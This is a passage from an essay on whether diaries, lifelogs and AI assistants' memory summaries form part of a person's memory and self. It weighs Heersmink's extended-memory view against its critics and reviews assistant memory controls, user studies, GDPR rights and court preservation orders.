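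In another project Heersmink describes, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues used photos, letters and music to make short films about the lives of twelve people with Alzheimer's or milder impairment. The patients and their families helped direct the films, and felt that the films helped preserve the patients' personhood. That is a good reason to make them, though people could feel the same about a film that was only a touching reminder.

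Lynne Rudder Baker objects that if people's belongings are part of them, a person becomes a constantly shifting collection of parts and doesn't last. Heersmink replies that objects are often more stable than brains. A journal can stay the same for decades, and a person with Alzheimer's may cope at home because the cups and the telephone are where they have always been. Heersmink doesn't try to answer Eric Olson, who thinks that people are animals and that memory isn't what makes them who they are. Anyone who agrees with Olson will reject Heersmink's argument whether or not notebooks can count as memory.

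### A diary, a camera archive and a memory summary

Clark and Chalmers's conditions concern access, reliance, trust and endorsement. Otto can easily get at the information in his notebook, uses it regularly, believes it without checking, and put it there because he accepted it. Heersmink treats integration as a matter of degree and adds factors such as how easily a person can edit the record and how well it captures experiences that fit their story. Osler's account of his work also lists personalization. The table gives a rough assessment of three records that Nadia might have.

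| | Paper diary | SenseCam archive | Assistant's memory summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Good if she carries it, poor if it is in the attic | Needs a computer and some searching | Good while she has the account, but the summary may omit things the assistant has stored |
| Reliance | Low unless she often rereads it | High for some patients, low for most people | The assistant may use its memory every day, but she may rarely read the summary |
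| Trust | Usually high, since she wrote it | High for whatever was in view | Varies, and she may not be able to trace a claim to its source |
| Personalization | Her own words and concerns | Her own viewpoint, but the camera chose the moments | About her, in words she didn't choose |
| Endorsement | She accepted each entry as she wrote it | None when the camera took the pictures | Usually none |
| Who changes it | She does | She does, if she edits it | The provider's software, often without asking her |

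A diary could be as much a part of Nadia's memory as Otto's notebook is of his, but only if she used it the way he uses his notebook. A SenseCam archive comes closest to Otto's notebook when a patient looks through it regularly.

An assistant's memory summary meets the endorsement criterion least well. Derek could read the line that calls him a runner and agree with it, but the software may replace it next week with one he hasn't approved.

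Changing without its owner's consent isn't enough to rule a record out as part of the self, since people's own memories also change without their consent. But on Conway's account, Nadia's memories change partly with her own goals, while an assistant's summary can also change because a company redesigned its software.

Heersmink also allows that a record written by someone else could be part of the self, because he thinks people can share a memory system. He gives the example of a long-married couple trying to recall which shows they once saw. The wife remembers that the singer John Hanson was in one of them, which helps her husband come up with the title, *Desert Song*. Neither had recalled the title alone, but both had been there, so either could have objected to a wrong answer.

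Having someone else choose the material can also go badly. Crete-Nishihata and colleagues had the partners of five patients choose 24 SenseCam pictures and narrate them. Three of the patients preferred the full, unedited set. One could tell that her partner had made the selection, and she was a little annoyed because he had picked things that meant something to him and not to her.

Crete-Nishihata and colleagues concluded that people should be able to edit such records to match their current view of the past. Heersmink agrees, because a record that fits its owner's story is easier to integrate into her memory. But editing makes the record worse evidence of the past. Suppose Nadia once complained in her work journal that trainees interrupted her all morning, and she now changes the entry to say she enjoyed teaching them. The journal fits her story better, but she can no longer use it to learn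 how she felt at the time.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extended Epistemology* describes a further problem with trusting the notebook. Otto can't use the notebook to show that it is reliable, and his memory is too poor to check it. Derek would face the same circularity if he asked his assistant whether its summary of him was fair, because the answer might come from the same stored information. The review points out that most theories of knowledge face some problem of circularity. Derek can also easily avoid this by asking his daughter.

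An assistant can also use an old diary to produce text its owner didn't write. Osler's *Talking to Myself With AI* (2026) takes up Schechtman's recent discussion of Michelle Huang, who gave ChatGPT her old diaries so she could talk to her younger self. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the diaries have a better claim to be part of her memory than the conversation does, because she had endorsed the entries by writing them but had not endorsed ChatGPT's replies.

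### Causes, stores and unread pictures

A photograph may cause someone to remember an event without being part of the memory. Heersmink accepts that the pictures in the patient studies seem to work as cues, but he argues that if a patient can't retrieve a memory without a picture, the picture is part of her overall memory system.

That doesn't seem to follow, because a lifelog could be needed to retrieve a memory without being part of it. Heersmink's case is stronger when the brain has lost the memory and only the lifelog holds the information. He says the lifelog can then literally be the patient's autobiographical memory. Even so, it may give her only the facts. She could learn from the pictures that she went to a wedding and still not remember it.

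Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, objects that Clark and Chalmers treat memory too much like a store of information, when remembering may be better understood as something a person does. This fits Conway's evidence that people assemble memories each time they recall them. Loader's objection weakens the comparison between Otto's notebook and ordinary memory, but it applies less to Heersmink's later work, in which, as Osler describes it, a person constructs a memory by combining information from the brain and an object.

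A simpler problem is that hardly anyone looks at most lifelogs. Schechtman compares the facts of a life to an archive and the self-narrative to a biography written from it, so a person emerges only once someone has interpreted the facts. If Nadia has never opened her thirty thousand pictures, they contribute nothing to her story.

A defender of Heersmink could reply that people aren't thinking about most of their memories at any given moment either, and we still count those as theirs. But a memory can affect Nadia when she isn't thinking about it. She might dread Sunday evenings for years without connecting the dread to the firm. A picture on a disk can't affect her like that until someone opens it. Heersmink can accept this, because he takes into account how often a person uses a record.

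An assistant's memory is harder to classify because it can have an effect even if the user never reads it. A stored note that Derek avoids large gatherings might influence the introduction the assistant drafts for him to send to his new colleagues. On Schechtman's view, that doesn't make the trait part of his identity, because he can't explain how it fits his life if he doesn't know the note exists. The trait would become part of his identity only if he included it in his story about himself, perhaps by keeping a sentence in the draft that describes him as a quiet man.

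### A point of view, and the tools for forming it

Leuenberger rejects Heersmink's conclusion because she thinks he has the wrong idea of a self. She describes the self as a perspective from which a person experiences the present as part of her own life. A perspective isn't an object, so it can't be partly in a notebook. Technology can still shape it. Someone who had to watch a video of their clumsiest moments every day would probably come to see themselves as clumsier. A lifelog can also help restore the perspective for a while, for instance by letting a person with severe dementia see her present situation as part of her whole life.

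She concludes that autobiographical memories contribute to the self only indirectly. If she is right, Heersmink's inference from memory to self fails for memories in the brain as well as for those in a lifelog. Her argument may show that a photo album isn't part of the self, but not that the album matters less to the self than a memory does.

Postan's account allows a record to be neither part of the self nor merely a check on it. She writes mainly about information on people's bodies and health, and in *Bioinformation in Embodied Identity Narratives* she proposes that it plays several roles in self-narratives. It can supply content for a story, help someone interpret what is already there, or serve as a tool for working out the story without ending up in it. When Derek worried about forgetting words, a sleep tracker might have reassured him by showing how little he had slept that week, without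 him having to start thinking of himself as a bad sleeper.

Some information needs more interpretation than other information. Leuenberger's example is a temperature of 39°C, which means one thing for a teething toddler and another for a man who was due at a friend's wedding. A text message that says "I am breaking up with you" needs less, because it already implies a past and a future. Patterns, such as a label that software derives from a person's behaviour, fall in between. Many lines in an assistant's summary are patterns. When Derek reads that he tends to avoid large gatherings, the software has already interpreted his behaviour, and he can't see the two refusals it used.

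For Postan, a trait isn't part of someone's identity merely because others attribute it to them. Françoise Baylis gives other people's views more weight, and describes identity as a balance between how a person sees herself and how others see her. On her view, if all Derek's friends thought he was unsociable, that might count towards his identity even if he disagreed. It is less clear that an assistant's summary should count, since it isn't another person's view of him.

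### People who don't live by a story

Galen Strawson rejects the idea that everyone experiences life as a narrative. In a passage Postan quotes, he writes, "I have absolutely no sense of my life as a narrative with a form". He says he has no great interest in his past and experiences himself only in short, separate episodes. He still has friendships and commitments, so he doubts that people need a narrative to live well. He also thinks that turning one's life into a story encourages people to invent things and can lead them away from the truth about themselves.

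Postan answers that Strawson demands too much of a self-narrative. She says it doesn't need a plot, and that people form one mostly by living, feeling and acting. She also cites Catriona Mackenzie and Jacqui Poltera, who argue that Strawson's own account of himself connects his experiences enough to count as a self-narrative. As for invention, she says people can't make sense of a life without selecting and interpreting, and that the reality constraint excludes the worst inventions.

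This defence makes the claim that people live by narratives much less informative than it seemed. If a narrative is any reasonably connected way of understanding one's life, almost everyone has one. Mackenzie and Poltera also discuss Elyn Saks, whose memoir describes how psychosis took away any fixed point from which she could organize her experiences. Her case shows how terrible that loss can be, but not that someone like Strawson, who reports no such distress, is missing anything.

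If Strawson is right about himself, Heersmink's argument doesn't apply to him, because a diary can't become part of his self through a narrative he doesn't have. The diary could still be useful evidence, and it might even be part of his memory. Strawson's objection also matters for assistants that offer to summarize a user's life, because some users may have no life story for the summary to match, and may not want one.

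### When an update replaces Otto's places

Robert Clowes's Cloud-Otto, a version of Otto whose app stops storing his favourite places in New York, is a good test of these views. In Osler's retelling, the change comes with a new subscription model, and nobody tells Cloud-Otto. The next time he wants to go to a favourite place, the app sends him somewhere most visitors like.

If the list was part of Otto's memory, the company has damaged Otto. Clark said that destroying the original notebook "surely is harm to the person". Replacing the list may be worse than erasing it, because a blank page would at least show Otto that something was missing, whereas he trusts the false information that replaced his memories. The tourist sites wouldn't count as his memories under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, since he never endorsed them, but he would act on them as if they were.

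If the list was only evidence, the company has replaced a reliable source about what Otto likes with a misleading one. That can still be a serious wrong, especially if he had no other source. But the harm comes later, when he looks for his favourite café and can't find it, or starts to believe that he has always loved Times Square. For Postan, the new places would become part of his identity only if he included them in his own story, which he might do after enough visits.

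The difference is easiest to see if the company notices its mistake and restores the list before Otto wakes up. If the list was part of him, he was damaged for a few hours, as if he had briefly lost some memories in his sleep. He lost nothing if it was evidence, because he didn't need it while he slept. Many people would probably find it hard to care about the damage, which suggests that the original case worries them because of its effect on what Otto can think and do.

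Both sides have reason to object to that effect. Heersmink says we shouldn't interfere with people's lifelogs, diaries and photo albums because they can be parts of people's minds. Leuenberger denies that they are parts of the self, but says that people must give informed consent before anyone destroys, withholds or substantially alters records that help them uphold their self-narratives. They would both want the company to ask Otto first.

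Osler also imagines LLM-Otto, who relies on a chatbot's memory. Cloud-Otto could scroll through his list and might notice that it looked odd. When LLM-Otto asks where he likes to have lunch, he gets a single answer, which may sound just as confident after the chatbot has lost his preferences. If the chatbot gave Nadia the wrong café, she would remember her real favourite and be annoyed, but LLM-Otto might go there.

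## Who decides what is kept, summarized and recalled

People have more say over some kinds of records than others. The table compares a notes app that stores its files on the user's computer, such as Obsidian, with an online photo service and an AI assistant.

| Who decides | Local notes app | Photo service | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The owner, one note at a time | Whoever takes the picture | The user chooses what to type, and the software chooses what to turn into memories |
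| Retention | The owner, as long as the disk lasts | The owner, within the company's storage limits | The software, unless the user deletes something |
| Summary | The owner, if she ever writes one | Software that builds albums and montages | A language model following the company's instructions |
| Resurfacing | The owner, by searching or browsing | Software, apart from the people and dates the owner excludes | Software that judges what is relevant, apart from topics the user rules out |

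People who keep their own notes decide what to keep, summarize and recall, so they do all the work. An AI assistant's user does almost none of this work and influences the record mainly through what she types. She usually chooses what to type for some other reason, such as finding a mistake in a contract.

### What an assistant's controls leave out

People can change what ChatGPT remembers about them, but OpenAI lists no setting that lets them see or change the rules for deciding what is worth remembering.

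The easiest place to start is the memory summary page, where users can read the highlights and add information about themselves. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for more detail on any item, but the answer comes from the same software that wrote the summary.

Users can also correct the summary. Derek could highlight the line that calls him a runner and type that he gave up after two weeks. That fixes the current line, but his request for a running plan is still in his February chat, and what ChatGPT draws from past chats can change as it updates what seems most useful. The correction also doesn't stop ChatGPT from treating the next plan he asks about as a habit.

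Topic instructions, such as asking ChatGPT not to mention someone, work only for limits that people put into words, and many limits are less direct. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of AI companion users, treats attempts to close, redirect or restart a conversation as evidence of how far people expect memory to reach. For example, a woman who abandons a chat about her mother's illness may have set a limit without changing any settings.

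Deletion takes several steps because ChatGPT can draw on the same information from several places. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned the information, then to check for it in the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The company may still keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Users can also delete everything in the summary at once, which turns memory off but leaves their chats in place. If they later turn memory back on, ChatGPT might reach the same conclusions from those chats. With Claude, by contrast, conversations that take place while a user has paused memory don't enter it later, according to Anthropic.

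ChatGPT and Claude both offer chats that add nothing to memory, but users must choose one before sending the first message. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can still use existing memories unless the user also selects "Unpersonalized", and saving it makes it an ordinary chat. Claude also lets users turn memory off for a single ordinary chat, though it may still find that chat when it searches past conversations.

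Temporary chats can skew a record too. If Nadia had used them for her late-night complaints, her assistant would never have written about burnout. It might have described her as a contented lawyer and been unable to help when she asked why she left.

Defaults matter because many people never change them. Anthropic turns memory on by default for individual accounts but leaves sensitive topics off. On a work account, the employer decides whether memory is available. If the employer turns it off, Claude keeps what it has stored about the staff but stops using it, and the staff can't view or delete it while memory is off. Teenagers are at about the age when people start to build a life story, and parents can manage some of the controls on their linked ChatGPT accounts.

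### Whose statements become records

OpenAI doesn't show its users the rules its software follows, but anyone can read the rules in the twelve open-source projects that Feng and colleagues examined. One of them, GAIA, counts only the user's own statements as evidence about the user, so that the assistant's guesses aren't later treated as facts. Miru, a companion app, also stores what the model infers during conversation. If a man jokes that he hates everyone, GAIA might store nothing, while Miru might record that he is lonely. Another companion, N.E.K.O, keeps a history of the user's corrections. People can't tell from a reply whether it draws on something they said, something the system inferred or something it told them earlier.

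Some AI assistants revise what they store about the user while she is away. One called Sentient can use idle time to merge duplicate records, resolve contradictions and update its description of her. OpenClaw's optional "dreaming" job moves recent material into lasting memory without notifying her. If an assistant treated Nadia's hatred of her workload and her love of teaching the trainees as a contradiction, it could discard one of them even though both were true.

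A user can also add to the record by doing nothing. Miru's prompt tells the model that a long absence may signal coldness, and the app stores users' responses to its earlier messages as part of its account of the relationship. Someone who spends a week in hospital without her phone could return to a companion that treats her as distant. Feng and colleagues found no code that shows users this account, so she would have no obvious way to correct it.

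They argue that users should always be able to inspect and correct records about themselves, including inferences and revisions. Users don't have to read everything, though. Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, and some chose not to read their companion's diaries or letters out of respect for it. One of them still stepped in when her companion revealed her occupation in a forum post, because she cared what it told other people about her.

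Even a rule that favours the user may not be followed. Some projects enforce limits in code, while others rely only on instructions in the model's prompt. The code alone isn't enough to determine how often models fail to follow such instructions.

### How well people know the settings

In *Ghost of the past* (2024), 28 of 40 participants did not know that the chatbot was using memory. ChatGPT's memory was new that year, but later studies also found confusion. People interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) had no clear idea of how memory worked, including those with technical backgrounds, one of whom was an AI researcher who had never used the feature. A participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), an interview study with disabled people, first learned from the interviewer that assistants keep memories.

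Making memory settings easier to find can lead more people to use them. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten computer science students did office-style tasks with a simulated chatbot. In the first session, the controls for memory and model training were behind the profile icon, as they are in ChatGPT, and nobody looked for them. In the second, a panel pointed out sensitive details in the students' messages and displayed both controls. Eight students explored the controls and five used at least one.

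The students were handling documents the researchers had given them, so they may have cared less than they would about their own secrets. One student stopped using the panel to hide personal details after he turned off memory and model training. If other people react the same way, a privacy control could lead them to reveal more.

People who badly want to remove something can also struggle to do so. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) surveyed 146 people who had wanted an AI to forget something they had told it. Some found out only afterwards that the assistant had kept the information. Others couldn't find the right entry in a long list, or deleted it and still weren't sure it was gone. A few did nothing because they didn't know what would work. The survey included only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, so it can't show how common this experience is.

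People may also judge controls by how easily they understand them. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) found that people were more willing to use a chatbot for emotional support if it offered deletion than if it offered a switch for memory. However, people who want the option to delete may not use it.

In early 2026, OpenAI told users on its help page, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers." *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) checked that claim against 7,051 memory updates and found that users had asked for only 4.64% of them, close to the 4% in Dash and colleagues' data. Users did have some control because they could delete memories they hadn't asked for, but they first had to look through what had been saved.

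### What European law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union rights over these records, and Britain has a similar law. The table shows how Derek might use four of these rights.

| Right | What Derek can ask for | Where it may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the data the company has about him, and what it uses them for | The copy may not explain why the software kept one remark and ignored another |
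| Rectification | Correction of false data and completion of incomplete data | Completeness depends on the purpose, and the company could argue that an assistant doesn't need to know about his daughter |
| Erasure | Deletion in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data | There are exceptions, including for legal claims |
| Portability | A machine-readable copy of data he provided, when the company relies on his consent or a contract | European regulators' guidance excludes data the company inferred |

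The right of access is already useful. Participants in Dash and colleagues' study used it to get the chat histories they donated. Anthropic includes Claude's memories in the data users can export.

The first three rights probably extend to inferences. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, wanted a copy of an exam he had failed. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The court was applying an earlier law, but the GDPR defines personal data in much the same way. By that reasoning, "tends to avoid large social gatherings" is Derek's personal data even though a model inferred it.

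Correcting an inference may be harder than getting a copy of it. The court noted that Nowak couldn't use his right to rectification to change his wrong answers, because they accurately showed what he had known at the time. Similarly, Nadia's complaints are an accurate record of what she typed. She would have a better case against the claim that she left law because of burnout, but a company might reply that this is a fair reading of her messages. The GDPR lets people complete a record by adding their own statement, which may suit a disputed interpretation better than a ruling on whether it is true.

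Assistants also store information about people whom users merely mention. Garimella writes that these people can't request deletion and that the GDPR has no clean answer to the problem. This overstates the legal gap, because the GDPR gives rights to any identifiable living person, whoever supplied the data, but he is largely right in practice. For example, if an assistant has a note that Derek's brother resents him, the brother has no reason to suspect the note exists, and the company may not be able to tell whose brother it is about.

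If the brother did find out about the note, he might want it erased, while Derek might see it as part of his own story. Giving the brother a copy could also reveal what Derek had said in private, and under the GDPR, providing a copy must not harm other people's rights.

### Courts, closures and advertisers

A court can override a user's decision to delete something. The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. On 13 May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, 2025).

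OpenAI objected to the order to preserve user data and lost. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Judge Sidney Stein accepted the inference that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The order also covered users who had deleted chats about private matters, such as a divorce or a diagnosis.

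The two sides later agreed, in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), to end this duty as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, as MLex explains in *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It also had to keep preserving output from certain accounts. In December, Wang refused to reconsider a separate order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). The lawsuit was still active in autumn 2026, as OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* shows.

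The order required OpenAI to keep the deleted logs separate, so they were unlikely to resurface in ChatGPT. The order probably had little effect on the stories people told about themselves. But anyone who deleted a chat that spring to put something behind them may have been wrong to think the chat was gone.

Companies can also end a record that its owner wants to keep. Humane, which made a wearable AI pin with a camera, sold most of its assets to HP in February 2025. It gave owners ten days to download their photos, videos and notes before it deleted them. After Meta bought it, Limitless stopped selling its pendant and wound down Rewind. Exporting the data in time may not help much if the owner is left with thousands of files and no software to search them.

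A redesign can disrupt a user's record even if the service continues. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says the old list of saved memories was a large part of why they had stayed with ChatGPT. They had written the list deliberately, as "a lightweight configuration layer", and found the change very disruptive. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the old list.

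Advertisers may have an interest in these records too. Garimella points out that a memory file contains much of what an advertising profile would need, such as what a person is worried about, recovering from or trying to buy. He raises this as a question for research and doesn't claim that OpenAI uses memory that way. Since December 2025, however, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose ads in many countries. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States, based partly on the conversation's topic and past chats.

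An ad chosen this way could remind someone of a description without stating it. Derek might laugh at ads for running shoes, but Nadia might find a month of ads for burnout retreats harder to dismiss. Advertising could also affect what a company wants its software to remember, since "burnt out" helps sell more products than "good at explaining things". This concern rests only on incentives, because the companies don't publish enough about their rules for outsiders to check.

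### Taking memories to another assistant

A user who dislikes how one assistant handles memory can try another. Claude can import memories from other assistants and export its own. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes imports as experimental and explains that Claude extracts the key information and lets the user review it. Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work.

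A second model therefore summarizes the first model's summary. If Derek moved his ChatGPT summary to Claude, Claude might keep his old job and his preference for short answers but drop the line about running, which would be an improvement. It might also drop a line about his daughter that he had added by hand, and he would have to notice the loss and add the line again. For his life story, he would do better to save the July chat itself, which still shows the date and that he said "maybe".

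### Software that writes and people who decide

Most people won't keep a record by hand. They rarely ask ChatGPT to remember anything, and they seldom look through the lifelogs they already have. The interviewer for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* suggested letting users decide, message by message, what an assistant should remember. Some participants liked the idea of more control, but objections included that it felt like too much information and that the assistant might just need better training. Software can also save something before anyone knows it matters, as it could have with Derek's question about bookkeeping courses.

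But software lacks information about which events mattered to someone, and people want different things from a record. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), one participant thought it important to preserve every memory, while another wanted to block some for a while and bring them back later. No automatic rule would suit them both. Writing the record also makes people think about what happened, which they miss if software writes it for them.

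Each side is right about a different kind of statement. Software can reliably record that Derek asked about courses in July, which he probably wouldn't have written down himself. Only he can say whether he was planning a new career or just passing the time. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) suggests a memory view that separates what the user said from what the system concluded. An assistant could then save plain facts automatically and ask for approval only before saving a conclusion about someone's character or motives. People would get fewer requests, but they might still approve anything that sounded roughly right.

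Dash and colleagues propose stepping in earlier, with a tool called Attribution Shield. It warns people before they send a message that could produce a sensitive memory and suggests other wording. In tests, more than 94% of the reworded messages kept the information from being linked to the user. The tool could turn Derek's question about forgetting words at 46 into a general question about people in their forties. He might get a less helpful answer, though, if the new wording left out how badly he had slept.

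Xu and colleagues built Fence, a system that lets users set rules in advance for what an AI remembers. In a survey, they first collected 179 incidents in which people wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted the information into 15 categories, such as health, family, romantic relationships, negative self-image and traumatic events. Fence checks each conversation against the categories a user has chosen to protect, and all 15 are on by default. If a conversation matches a protected category, nothing from it enters memory, and the whole conversation disappears after 24 hours unless the user intervenes.

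Fifteen people tried Fence and a conventional memory page in sessions of about an hour. They found Fence easier to use and understand, and trusted it more. The sessions were short and used scenarios adapted from the participants' own experience, so the results reflect first impressions rather than long-term use.

The categories make sense for privacy, but they also cover much of what people put in their life stories. With every category on, Fence would probably have kept Nadia's late-night complaints out of memory, along with the burnout summary. It would also have removed Derek's July chat, since Xu and colleagues give job hunting while still employed as an example of something people might not want an AI to remember. He would have lost the best evidence that he was thinking about a change before the warehouse closed. Fence lets users relax the protection for a single conversation, but in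 July Derek had no reason to think that chat was worth keeping.

Showing the sources of a memory makes it easier to question, even though the software still writes it. One participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* wanted the assistant to indicate when a stored fact was shaping an answer, and why. ChatGPT's Sources list does part of this for some replies. If the line about Derek and large gatherings linked to the January and June chats, he could check them before deciding whether to keep it.
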